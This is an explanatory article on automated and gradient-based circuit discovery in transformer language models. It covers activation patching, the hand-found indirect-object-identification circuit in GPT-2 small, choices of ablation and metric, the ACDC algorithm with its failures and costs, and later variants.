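# Automated and gradient-based circuit discovery in language models

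## What a circuit is and how the search for circuits was automated

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow. Until 2023, they found circuits in language models largely by hand, over many rounds of experiments. Since then, several groups have written algorithms that automate much of the search. Nearly all of these represent the model as a graph of components joined by edges and look for the few edges that the behaviour depends on.

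### A transformer drawn as a graph

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the early research on circuits was done on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it compares a query vector with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. The comparison gives each of these positions a weight, and the head copies over a mixture of their value vectors in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" the positions with large weights. An MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, or ordinary feed-forward network) processes each position separately.

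Attention heads and MLP blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as a shared memory. Every component reads the stream and adds its output to it. The stream leaving an attention layer is the stream that entered it plus the outputs of all the heads in that layer, and the MLP block then adds its own output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

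Each layer adds to the vectors it receives and never overwrites them, so the input to any component is the sum of the original token vectors and the output of each earlier component. For example, the input to head 9 in layer 9, written 9.9 (layers and heads count from zero), is the sum of 118 vectors: the token vectors, the outputs of the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8, and the outputs of nine MLP blocks. An experimenter can change one of these vectors and leave the other 117 alone, which justifies drawing an edge from every component to every later one, however many layers lie between them.

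These nodes and edges form the model's computational graph, and a circuit is a subgraph of it. If a head's query, key and value inputs count separately, head 9.9 has 354 incoming edges and GPT-2 small has a little under 32,500 in all. This is consistent with the round figure of 32,000 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). A running model keeps a single sum and reuses it instead of computing each edge separately, so the graph is only one way to describe the computation. Another could use single neurons as nodes, for example.

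### Patching one activation

Activation patching is the basic experiment for testing whether a node or edge matters. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and shows how the output changes. The standard example task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

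TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for a widely used interpretability library, gives numbers for a sentence of this kind. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The metric is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". For GPT-2 small, it is +3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted one, where the model favours "John".

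Patching needs one more run. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves every activation, then runs the corrupted prompt with a single activation overwritten by its saved clean value, and reads the metric again. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely. In the example, the full distance is 6.539, so a patch that made the two names equally likely would bring the metric to zero and score 3.202/6.539, or about 0.49.

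Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a sweep over almost the same pair of sentences, patching the residual stream at each layer and token position. In the early layers, the position that matters is the second mention of a name. This is true by construction at the very start, where no other token differs. Around layers 7 and 8, the position that matters shifts directly to the final token. The sweep shows where the model carries the information about which name came twice, but not what the model does with it. It also cannot detect anything the two prompts share, such as the model's recognition that a name should come next.

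The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting them one at a time changes nothing, so both look useless, but restoring them one at a time reveals both. If the behaviour needs both heads, only corrupting them reveals their role, because restoring one is not enough.

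Patching a whole component affects everything downstream of it. To test a single edge, the experimenter replaces one component's contribution to the input of one later component and leaves the earlier component's other outgoing edges unchanged. This is a form of path patching.

Logit difference uses the logits of only two tokens. A common alternative is the KL divergence, which compares the two models' full distributions over next tokens. For the full model's probabilities P and the patched model's probabilities Q, it is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

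### The circuit that people found by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and researchers have since used their answer to evaluate automated methods. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. As corrupted inputs they used sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but have no single right answer. For each head, they patched only its direct path to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. At the final token, these heads attend mostly to the indirect object ("Mary" in the example) and copy whatever name they attend to, so they were called name mover heads. Two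 other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, which reduces the logit difference. Wang and colleagues guess that these negative name movers help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong, but they did not test this.

The next task was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching paths into their query vectors identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, the same layers where the decisive information moves between tokens in Nanda's sweep. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from the final token to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to the first "John". They depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Some of these attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Others detect it through the token after the first "John", using information that other heads copy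 from one token to the next.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. These backup name movers do not normally move the name to the output, but they start doing so when the regular heads are missing. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. This effect, called self-repair, is a problem for any method that judges a component by removing it, because the compensation hides part of the component's importance. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation is usually partial, about 70% of the lost effect in one study, so the original component tends to remain visible.

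The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for it, all of which rely on ablation, which removes a component's information by setting its activation to an uninformative value such as an average.

- Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated.
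- Completeness is whether the circuit leaves out nothing that matters.
- Minimality is whether the circuit contains nothing that does not matter.

The IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, and every head in it made some measurable contribution. It did worse on completeness. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, out of an original 3.56, so the circuit leaves out some of what the model does. The circuit also includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks in place, and found that ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

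When Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the same task, corrupting the prompt by swapping a name and measuring the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

### The step that algorithms took over

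Conmy and colleagues found that researchers had followed much the same workflow to find several circuits by hand. One example is a study of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The researchers first chose the behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric, which was the probability of the years that make sense minus the probability of those that do not. They also chose the units of analysis, which might be whole heads and MLP blocks or something finer. They then ran a long series of patching experiments, working back from the output, to remove every component and connection that the behaviour did not need. Researchers repeat this cycle with slightly different prompts or units until the explanation satisfies them.

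The algorithms automate the patching, but people still choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the units, and work out what each surviving component does. Much of the value of the IOI study lies in that last step, because you could not tell from a list of 26 heads that four of them steer the attention of three others. *ACDC*, the best-known of the algorithms, returns a subgraph, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that it does not interpret the roles of the components.

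### From pruned heads to learned rankings, 2019–2026

The first ideas behind circuit discovery came from studies of how much of a transformer is dispensable. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed 20% of the attention heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT, a language model from Google, without noticeable harm. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied what individual heads contribute to translation. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in a model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, lowered its score by 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

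Researchers often test what a model has learned by training a small classifier, or probe, on its internal activations, but a capable probe may learn the task on its own. To reduce that risk, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched for a part of the model that already does the task.

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC because manual inspection was making it hard to extend circuit research to larger models. Compute was the other obstacle, since every patch requires its own run of the model. Nanda developed attribution patching to reduce that compute, and Syed, Rager and Conmy extended it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023).

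The faster estimates were less accurate, and in *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of cases where they fail. Two other 2024 methods, edge pruning and integrated gradients for edges, aimed to find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour more closely.

By then each new method came with its own evaluation, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a shared benchmark for comparing them. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learned one ranking of all components, which avoids training a new mask for every circuit size. Their method took first place on the benchmark, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The size of that lead is disputed, because *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) attributes the high score mostly to overshoot, meaning circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's. Most methods also start afresh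 for every model and task, whereas *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains one network on known circuits and applies it to new cases. Its results are preliminary, and it does not claim to beat the methods that search case by case.

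## Setting up the search: units, prompt pairs and metric

Before running a search algorithm, a researcher has to represent the model as a graph, write pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, decide what will replace an ablated activation, and choose a metric. Changing any one of these choices can change the circuit that the algorithm returns.

### Nodes, edges and how many there are

Most graphs in this literature have one node for each attention head and one for each MLP block. The number of edges follows from the residual stream, through which every component can feed every later one. In GPT-2 small, treat the token vectors as a single embedding node and number the layers L from 0 to 11. A head in layer L can read from the embedding, from 12L earlier heads and from L earlier MLP blocks, so it has 1 + 13L sources. An MLP block can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer, which gives it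 13 + 13L. If each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, the total is 32,491:

- Heads receive 12 × 3 × (1 + 13L) edges in layer L. Over all 12 layers, that makes 36 × 870 = 31,320.
- MLP blocks receive 13 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 1,014.
- The output receives 157, one each from the embedding, the 144 heads and the 12 MLP blocks.

Conmy and colleagues give a total of 32,923. The extra 432 is three per head, so they probably also counted the links from each head's query, key and value to its output.

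Without the split of each head's input into queries, keys and values, the graph would have only 11,611 edges, but it would show less about how one head influences another. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend by acting on their queries. A graph with merged inputs would contain the same edge if the S-inhibition heads instead changed what the name movers copy.

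An algorithm can search for nodes or for edges. There are far fewer nodes, so testing them takes less compute, but keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges. Head 9.9 has 76 outgoing edges, of which 72 go to the inputs of the heads in layers 10 and 11, three to MLP blocks and one to the output. Its main role in the IOI circuit, copying a name to the output, needs only the edge to the output. Mueller and colleagues compare circuits of different kinds by counting a node as all its outgoing edges. They count one neuron, meaning one of the 768 dimensions of a component's output vector, as 1/768 of each of that component's outgoing edges. Node circuits did poorly on their benchmark, which they attribute to the number of edges each node adds.

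Edges also distinguish circuits that give the same result when whole components are patched. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such circuits. In the first, component A affects the output through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts the signal. Only the second has a direct edge from A to the output. They advise starting with coarse units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and moving to finer units and then to paths once the search has narrowed.

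Heads and MLP blocks may be too coarse as units. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal neurons, which may not all serve one purpose. Conmy and colleagues ran their algorithm on single neurons in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, and the graph it returned had no unnecessary nodes. Other researchers use sparse features, learned directions in activation space that people can often interpret.

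### One node per token position

The graphs above treat a head as a single unit at every position in the text, but a head can do different jobs at different positions. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, researchers working by hand found a head with two functions at two positions. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions in their graph to save time, so their algorithm's output could not separate the two functions.

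A common workaround is to score each edge at each position and add up the scores. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two problems with this. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero and drops out of the circuit, although it matters a great deal at both. Summing also favours edges with small effects at many positions, so an edge that scores 1.5 at two positions ranks above one that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other.

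Haklay and colleagues tested how much this matters by ranking the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task in two ways, using scores estimated from gradients. One ranking added up absolute values, so that nothing could cancel, and the other added the signed scores over positions first. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% when a single method was applied to different subsets of the data. A similar comparison for the blurring of concentrated effects found a 17.5% difference between methods and 3.6% between data subsets.

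Their alternative puts a copy of every component at every position. It also needs a new kind of edge, because attention moves information between positions. At each position, a head receives edges from its query there and from its keys and values at that position and earlier ones. To score one of these edges, the method recomputes the head's output with only that key, value or query set to its corrupted value, then uses the gradient to estimate how far the change would move the metric. The resulting graph is much larger, with about 593,000 edges for IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

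Scores can only be averaged by position across prompts if the positions correspond, which they don't in ordinary text. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a dataset schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. The label "Subject" might cover "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the longer "Black Plague" in another prompt. The method scores edges on each prompt's full graph, adds up the scores of all edges between the same two spans, and averages over prompts. It then builds the circuit on this smaller graph of spans. For testing, it translates each chosen edge back into the edges it stands for in each prompt.

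Writing schemas takes work, so Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply them. The schemas improved when Claude was told which tokens most affected the model under study. For prompts about years, it then split the starting year into its first two and last two digits, as the human schema did. Without this information, Claude put all four digits into one span, and the small circuits built on that schema were less faithful.

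The position-aware method was tested on three tasks: IOI, completing a year with a larger number, and Winobias, which tests for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. On each task, position-aware circuits matched the model's top prediction about as often as much larger position-blind circuits. On the year task, they were smaller by orders of magnitude. Some of the difference comes from how edges are counted, since a position-blind circuit has to keep an edge at every position or at none. The method cannot mix prompts whose spans come in different orders, so IOI sentences that name the giver first need a separate circuit from those that name the giver second.

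### The corrupted prompt decides the question

Since patching cannot detect anything that the two prompts share, the choice of corrupted prompt determines what a search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence and what each can trace, and Mueller and colleagues generate eight variants of every sentence. Four examples, applied to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", are:

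| Change to the prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | John | Which name appears twice, and so both the identity and the position of the answer |
| "Mary" and "John" trade places throughout | John | The identity of the answer, which is still the first name |
| The second "John" becomes "Sarah" | None | Whether any name appears twice |
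| The names become Dan, David and Sarah | None | The names themselves, and whether any appears twice |

The first and third rows change the same word but test different things. With "Mary", both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching shows how the model identifies which name is repeated. A head that signalled only that some name had occurred twice would behave the same in both runs, so patching it would change nothing. With "Sarah", no name is repeated, so patching would reveal that head. Exchanging only the first two names would not help with a logit difference, because the answer is still "Mary" and a patch would have almost nothing to restore.

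Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt during exploration, because these help pin down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Some tasks have no obvious partner prompt. For the year task, researchers change the starting year so that it ends in "01", which makes almost any two-digit completion valid. A partner is harder to choose for Winobias, where one prompt reads "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a question about whom "she" refers to. Haklay and colleagues could have changed the pronoun, the professions or the stereotype, each of which would have isolated a different part of the mechanism, but they used an average over 16 examples of all types instead.

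Researchers can also corrupt a prompt without rewriting it, by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens for similar ones instead, because noise can push the model into states it never reaches on real text. In their IOI experiments with noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm the model's performance, although it normally helps by detecting the repeated name.

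### What replaces an ablated activation

When an algorithm removes an edge, it has to replace the missing activation. The simplest replacement is zero, which needs no second prompt and works for any task. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to be neutral. Using zeros, Conmy and colleagues recovered the exact circuit in transformers compiled from known programs, where corrupted activations had failed. On the documentation-string task, however, zeros gave a larger circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour much less well.

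Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts. This keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what is specific to one of them. The average may still be a vector that the model never produces on any real input. An activation from a corrupted prompt avoids that problem, since the model did produce it, and it also keeps everything that the two prompts share. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because more interpretability projects have used it. The price is a well-matched corrupted prompt for every clean one. (The name "resample ablation" sometimes refers to this method and sometimes to taking the value from a random other prompt of the same task.)

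Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask what an ablation is supposed to measure. A replacement value can hurt the model through deletion, by removing information that later components need. It can also hurt through spoofing, by inserting false information, so that later components treat the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

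a* = the value of a that minimises the average, over prompts X, of L(M(X, a), M(X))

Here M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the distance between them, such as KL divergence. Gradient descent finds a good approximation, usually starting from the mean.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the loss, and no other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss. A replacement drawn at random has an expected loss equal to an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that with a random other prompt, and 33% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the loss measured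 by the older methods. Optimal ablation also ranked components most like ablation with a corrupted prompt did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

The best constants for optimal ablation depend on which other edges are missing, and recomputing them for each of the thousands of candidate circuits that an algorithm tests would take too much compute. A constant fitted to one task's prompts can also carry information they share, such as that the next word should be a name, so a component that supplies this information may look unimportant. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with optimal ablation scored about the same as those discovered with mean ablation, and worse than those discovered with corrupted prompts. That comparison favours corrupted prompts, because the benchmark also used them to evaluate the circuits. Mueller and colleagues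 also fitted the constants separately instead of together with the circuit.

### Choosing a metric

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that sum, so a component that adds 1 to it gets the same credit whatever the other components do. The logit difference also ignores components that raise the logits of both names equally. Its main risk is false positives. In the TransformerLens example, a patch that broke the model and left the two names equally likely would score 0.49, as if it had restored half of the behaviour.

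Probabilities do not add up in this way. Raising the right token's logit by 2 lifts its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%. Even so, the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong answers is a convenient metric when there are many right answers, as in the year task.

KL divergence doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it suits any task in which the model predicts the next token. But it also measures changes unrelated to the task. Its gradient is also zero at the unmodified model, which causes problems for gradient-based methods.

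The choice of metric matters most for components that work against the right answer, such as the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping a name and then patched in clean activations, the probability metric detected only one of these heads, while logit difference and KL divergence detected both. The swap leaves the probability of the right name close to zero, so a harmful head can hardly lower it further. With random noise as the corruption, the probability metric detected both heads.

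Logit difference has a different problem when an algorithm removes edges step by step to keep the score high. Removing a negative name mover raises the score, so the algorithm always removes it. Conmy and colleagues obtained small subgraphs with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, and never recovered the negative heads with this metric. Requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference instead made the search unstable, because whether an edge looked useful depended on whether the score was currently above or below the target.

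KL divergence penalises departures in either direction, and Conmy and colleagues considered it the least flawed metric they had tried. But searches using it recovered the negative heads only at a very low threshold, and the resulting circuit had 443 edges and many heads that are not in the circuit found by hand.

Mueller and colleagues argue that the disagreement is partly about the goal. Someone looking for what supports a behaviour can reasonably reward only the components that help, but someone who wants the model's whole algorithm must also count those that hinder the behaviour. Their benchmark therefore scores every method both ways.

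## Testing edges one at a time: the ACDC algorithm

In ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), Conmy and colleagues start with the model's whole computational graph and try removing each edge once, working from the output back towards the input. They keep an edge only if removing it noticeably changes the model's predictions.

### How a run proceeds

The user supplies a graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. ACDC runs the model on the corrupted prompts once and saves every activation. It then runs only the clean prompts, and every removed edge carries its saved corrupted value. After each change, it computes the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining subgraph, averaged over the prompts. The divergence is zero when no edges have been removed.

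1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes it reads from.
2. Take the first node and one of the edges entering it. Give that edge its corrupted value and leave the rest of the graph as it stands.
3. Compute the KL divergence again. If it has risen by less than τ, drop the edge for good. Otherwise, put the edge back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

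By the time ACDC reaches a head, it has already tested all of that head's outgoing edges. If it removed all of them, the head can no longer affect the output, so removing its incoming edges makes no difference and ACDC removes those too. ACDC can remove whole branches of the graph this way.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, but τ limits only the rise in KL divergence from each removal, and the final KL divergence is the sum of these rises. For example, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes Python docstrings and has a graph of 1,377 edges. With τ at 0.095, ACDC kept 34 edges, and the KL divergence ended at 1.2, more than twelve times the threshold. With τ at 0.005, it kept 258 edges and ended at 0.33. The 34-edge circuit closely resembled the 37-edge one that people had proposed, but neither did the task well. On average, both scored the right variable name below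 a wrong one, while the full model scored it above. There is no rule for choosing τ in advance, so researchers usually try a range of values, running ACDC again for each.

### When two edges carry the same signal

Suppose that four edges, A to D, enter the output node. A and B carry the same signal, and either is enough on its own. C and D each contribute a little. With τ at 0.10 and invented KL values, a run might go like this:

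| Edge tested | KL before the test | KL without the edge | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Dropped |
| B | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Kept |
| C | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Dropped |
| D | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 | Dropped |

Removing edge A does no harm because edge B still carries the same signal. B is then the only source of that signal, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have dropped B and kept A. The order of testing alone decides which edge survives, and the finished circuit doesn't show that the other edge could do the same job. Testing each edge in the intact model would be worse, since A and B would both look unnecessary. ACDC keeps one of them because it tests each edge in what remains of the graph after the earlier removals.

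Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this kind of redundancy, in which an MLP block responds if either of two heads is active. ACDC found one of the two heads, while ranking heads by their gradients in the intact model found neither.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found signs of similar redundancy in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, the interchangeable edges into a component almost always came from heads with the same function. For example, several heads that detect the repeated name feed the same S-inhibition head. To address this, they test every edge in both directions, putting its corrupted value into the clean run and its clean value into the corrupted run, and compare the sum of the two rises with τ. In the toy example, restoring either A or B in a corrupted run would bring the signal back, so the test would keep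 both.

To measure the effect, they ran each version of ACDC 30 times with different random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs from the standard version differed by about 22 more edges, on average, than pairs from the two-way version. Removing the two-way circuits from the model also did more damage, as expected if they leave out less. But they were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

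*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC repeatedly on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and also found different edges that did the same job. The task was to continue a sequence by copying from its earlier occurrence. The paper recommends running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. In the toy example, this rule might discard both A and B, because with a random order each would survive only about half the runs. It was safer in the Pythia models, where the paper varied how common the tokens in the prompts were. The edges that recurred across most of these conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.

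Testing edges one at a time can also keep edges that the circuit does not need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a circuit with three components that each produce one bit, where the output is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The first bit is the right answer. The other two are copies of an irrelevant bit and cancel out. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would change nothing.

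Hadad and colleagues also proved what a greedy search of this kind can guarantee if it accepts a removal whenever the remaining circuit passes a fixed test of faithfulness. A single pass guarantees only that the search reaches, at some point, a circuit with at least one essential component. Repeating the passes until no single removal succeeds makes every remaining component essential on its own, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the graph's size, which means up to a billion tests for GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges.

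### What ACDC recovered

The best-known result comes from GPT-2 small on the year task, which Conmy and colleagues call Greater-Than. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that people had already found, and they covered all five of its component types.

The 68 edges are about a quarter of the 262 in the manual circuit, as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it. That total depends on their judgement, because they left out a group of edges that would have made up more than half of the circuit. The run used one chosen threshold, 0.01585, and measured the difference in probability between right and wrong years instead of KL divergence. Over the whole range of thresholds, that metric was much worse than KL divergence at telling the manually found edges from the rest. The result shows that ACDC can find a small, accurate part of a known circuit, but a researcher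 without a known circuit to compare against would not know which setting to trust.

On IOI, a run with τ at 0.0575 returned nine heads, all among the 26 that people had found. ACDC also helped Mathwin and colleagues study a behaviour that nobody had yet explained, which is how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The circuit it returned passes information about the name to the word "is", where the MLP block in layer 7 had more incoming edges than any other node. Two later heads read from that position to produce the pronoun. Mathwin and colleagues checked that these heads do attend to "is" when the model runs normally.

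### Where it fails

Conmy and colleagues list several failures of ACDC. For example, it finds the negative name movers only when τ is as low as about 0.004, because removing one of these heads raises the KL divergence too little to pass a higher threshold.

The order in which ACDC tests edges affected its results in at least one experiment. By default, ACDC tests later layers first and, within a layer, goes from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. On a task about repeating earlier text, in a two-layer model with only 305 edges, it did better when it went from the lowest-numbered head to the highest within each layer. Replacing KL divergence with each task's own metric made the search worse on both IOI and Greater-Than.

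The most surprising failures were on the two compiled transformers, one of which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", while the other reverses a list. ACDC recovered their circuits at any positive threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but not when it replaced them with corrupted activations. Part of the difficulty was that the corrupted inputs came from the same dataset, so the information about token positions was identical in both runs. The search could not find components that use only positions until Conmy and colleagues randomised that information as well.

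Some behaviours may have no small circuit in this kind of graph. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) ran ACDC on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small and scored each circuit as 1 minus the ratio of its KL divergence to the divergence with every edge cut, so a perfect match scores 1. On completing "The capital of France is", ACDC scored no higher than 0.72 at any of the three thresholds tried, but it reached at least 0.90 on each of the other nine behaviours.

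### What a search costs

ACDC needs about one forward pass over the whole set of prompts for each edge. Almost every component can feed every later one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. In GPT-2 small, it is about one and a half times the square of the number of heads. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, has 1,200 heads in 48 layers. It has eight times as many heads and MLP blocks combined as GPT-2 small, but 69 times as many edges, about 2.2 million. Each pass through the larger model also takes longer.

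ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes does not grow exponentially with the number of nodes, contrary to what Syed and colleagues wrote. It would grow exponentially if the search tried every possible subgraph.

In practice ACDC can need far fewer than one pass per edge, probably because it can skip a node once it has removed all the node's outgoing edges. Khadka measured between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour, and the largest circuit took the most. Conmy and colleagues' IOI run, which merged each head's query, key and value inputs, took eight minutes on one NVIDIA A100 processor. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

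### Making each test cheaper

Running the model at lower numerical precision can speed up the search, but doing so everywhere ruins the result. Rounding to 8 bits can erase the small change that a single edge makes, especially when the model adds it to the much larger sum in the residual stream. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps 32-bit precision only for the head whose edge is being tested, and uses 8 bits for the other heads and 16 for the remaining components. Since ACDC tests edges in a known order, the program can load the next head's 32-bit weights while still computing with the current ones.

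On IOI with GPT-2 small, PAHQ cut a run from 99 minutes to 21 and memory use from 6.23 to 4.24 gigabytes. With τ at 0.01, its circuits scored 0.85 for faithfulness, slightly below the 0.92 for ordinary ACDC but well above the 0.27 for ACDC with 8 bits throughout. PAHQ also ran on models up to GPT-2 XL, where the researchers found ordinary ACDC too computationally demanding to run for comparison. However, PAHQ still needs as many tests as ACDC, and that number grows with the square of the number of components. Even if each pass took no longer on a larger model, a nearly fivefold speed-up would only allow about 2.2 times as many components in the same time.

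Other researchers shrink the graph before the search begins. *APP* (2025) prunes the attention heads that matter least to the task, which cuts the search space by 56% on average, and then applies path patching to the rest. This reduced the computation by 60% to 93%, and the circuits overlapped substantially with those from path patching alone. Syed and colleagues use a quick estimate from gradients to discard most edges, then run ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, the combination matched the circuit found by hand better than the gradient estimate alone did.

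### Learning to search

ACDC has to run a new search for every behaviour. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single neural network, called a policy, to prune edges for many behaviours. The policy tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. At each step it can stop, remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once, or remove every remaining edge that leaves one component. One forward pass then measures the result, however many edges were removed. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

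The training set had twelve behaviours, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. Khadka froze the policy and applied it to seven behaviours outside the training set. It returned 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997 for the pronoun task, and 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.826 for a simple logic puzzle. Brief further training on each new behaviour gave circuits of 290 to 700 edges, with faithfulness from 0.89 to 0.995.

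ACDC's circuits were still smaller on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. The table shows four of them, and the policy had the extra training only for country capitals, which were not in its original training set.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: faithfulness | ACDC: passes | Policy: edges | Policy: faithfulness | Policy: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 0.94 | 4,383 | 464 | 0.98 | 2,529 |
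| IOI | 211 | 0.90 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 0.96 | 2,528 |
| Docstring | 502 | 0.94 | 19,940 | 725 | 0.89 | 2,448 |
| Country capitals | 113 | 0.72 | 5,171 | 650 | 0.89 | 2,364 |

The policy's pass count excludes training, which took about 600,000 passes, plus about 40,000 for each extra round. Without the extra rounds, the policy saves roughly 6,000 passes per behaviour compared with ACDC, so it would have to handle about a hundred behaviours to make up for its training. With them, it never would. Khadka does not claim to save total compute and presents the work as evidence that a search procedure can carry over from one behaviour to another.

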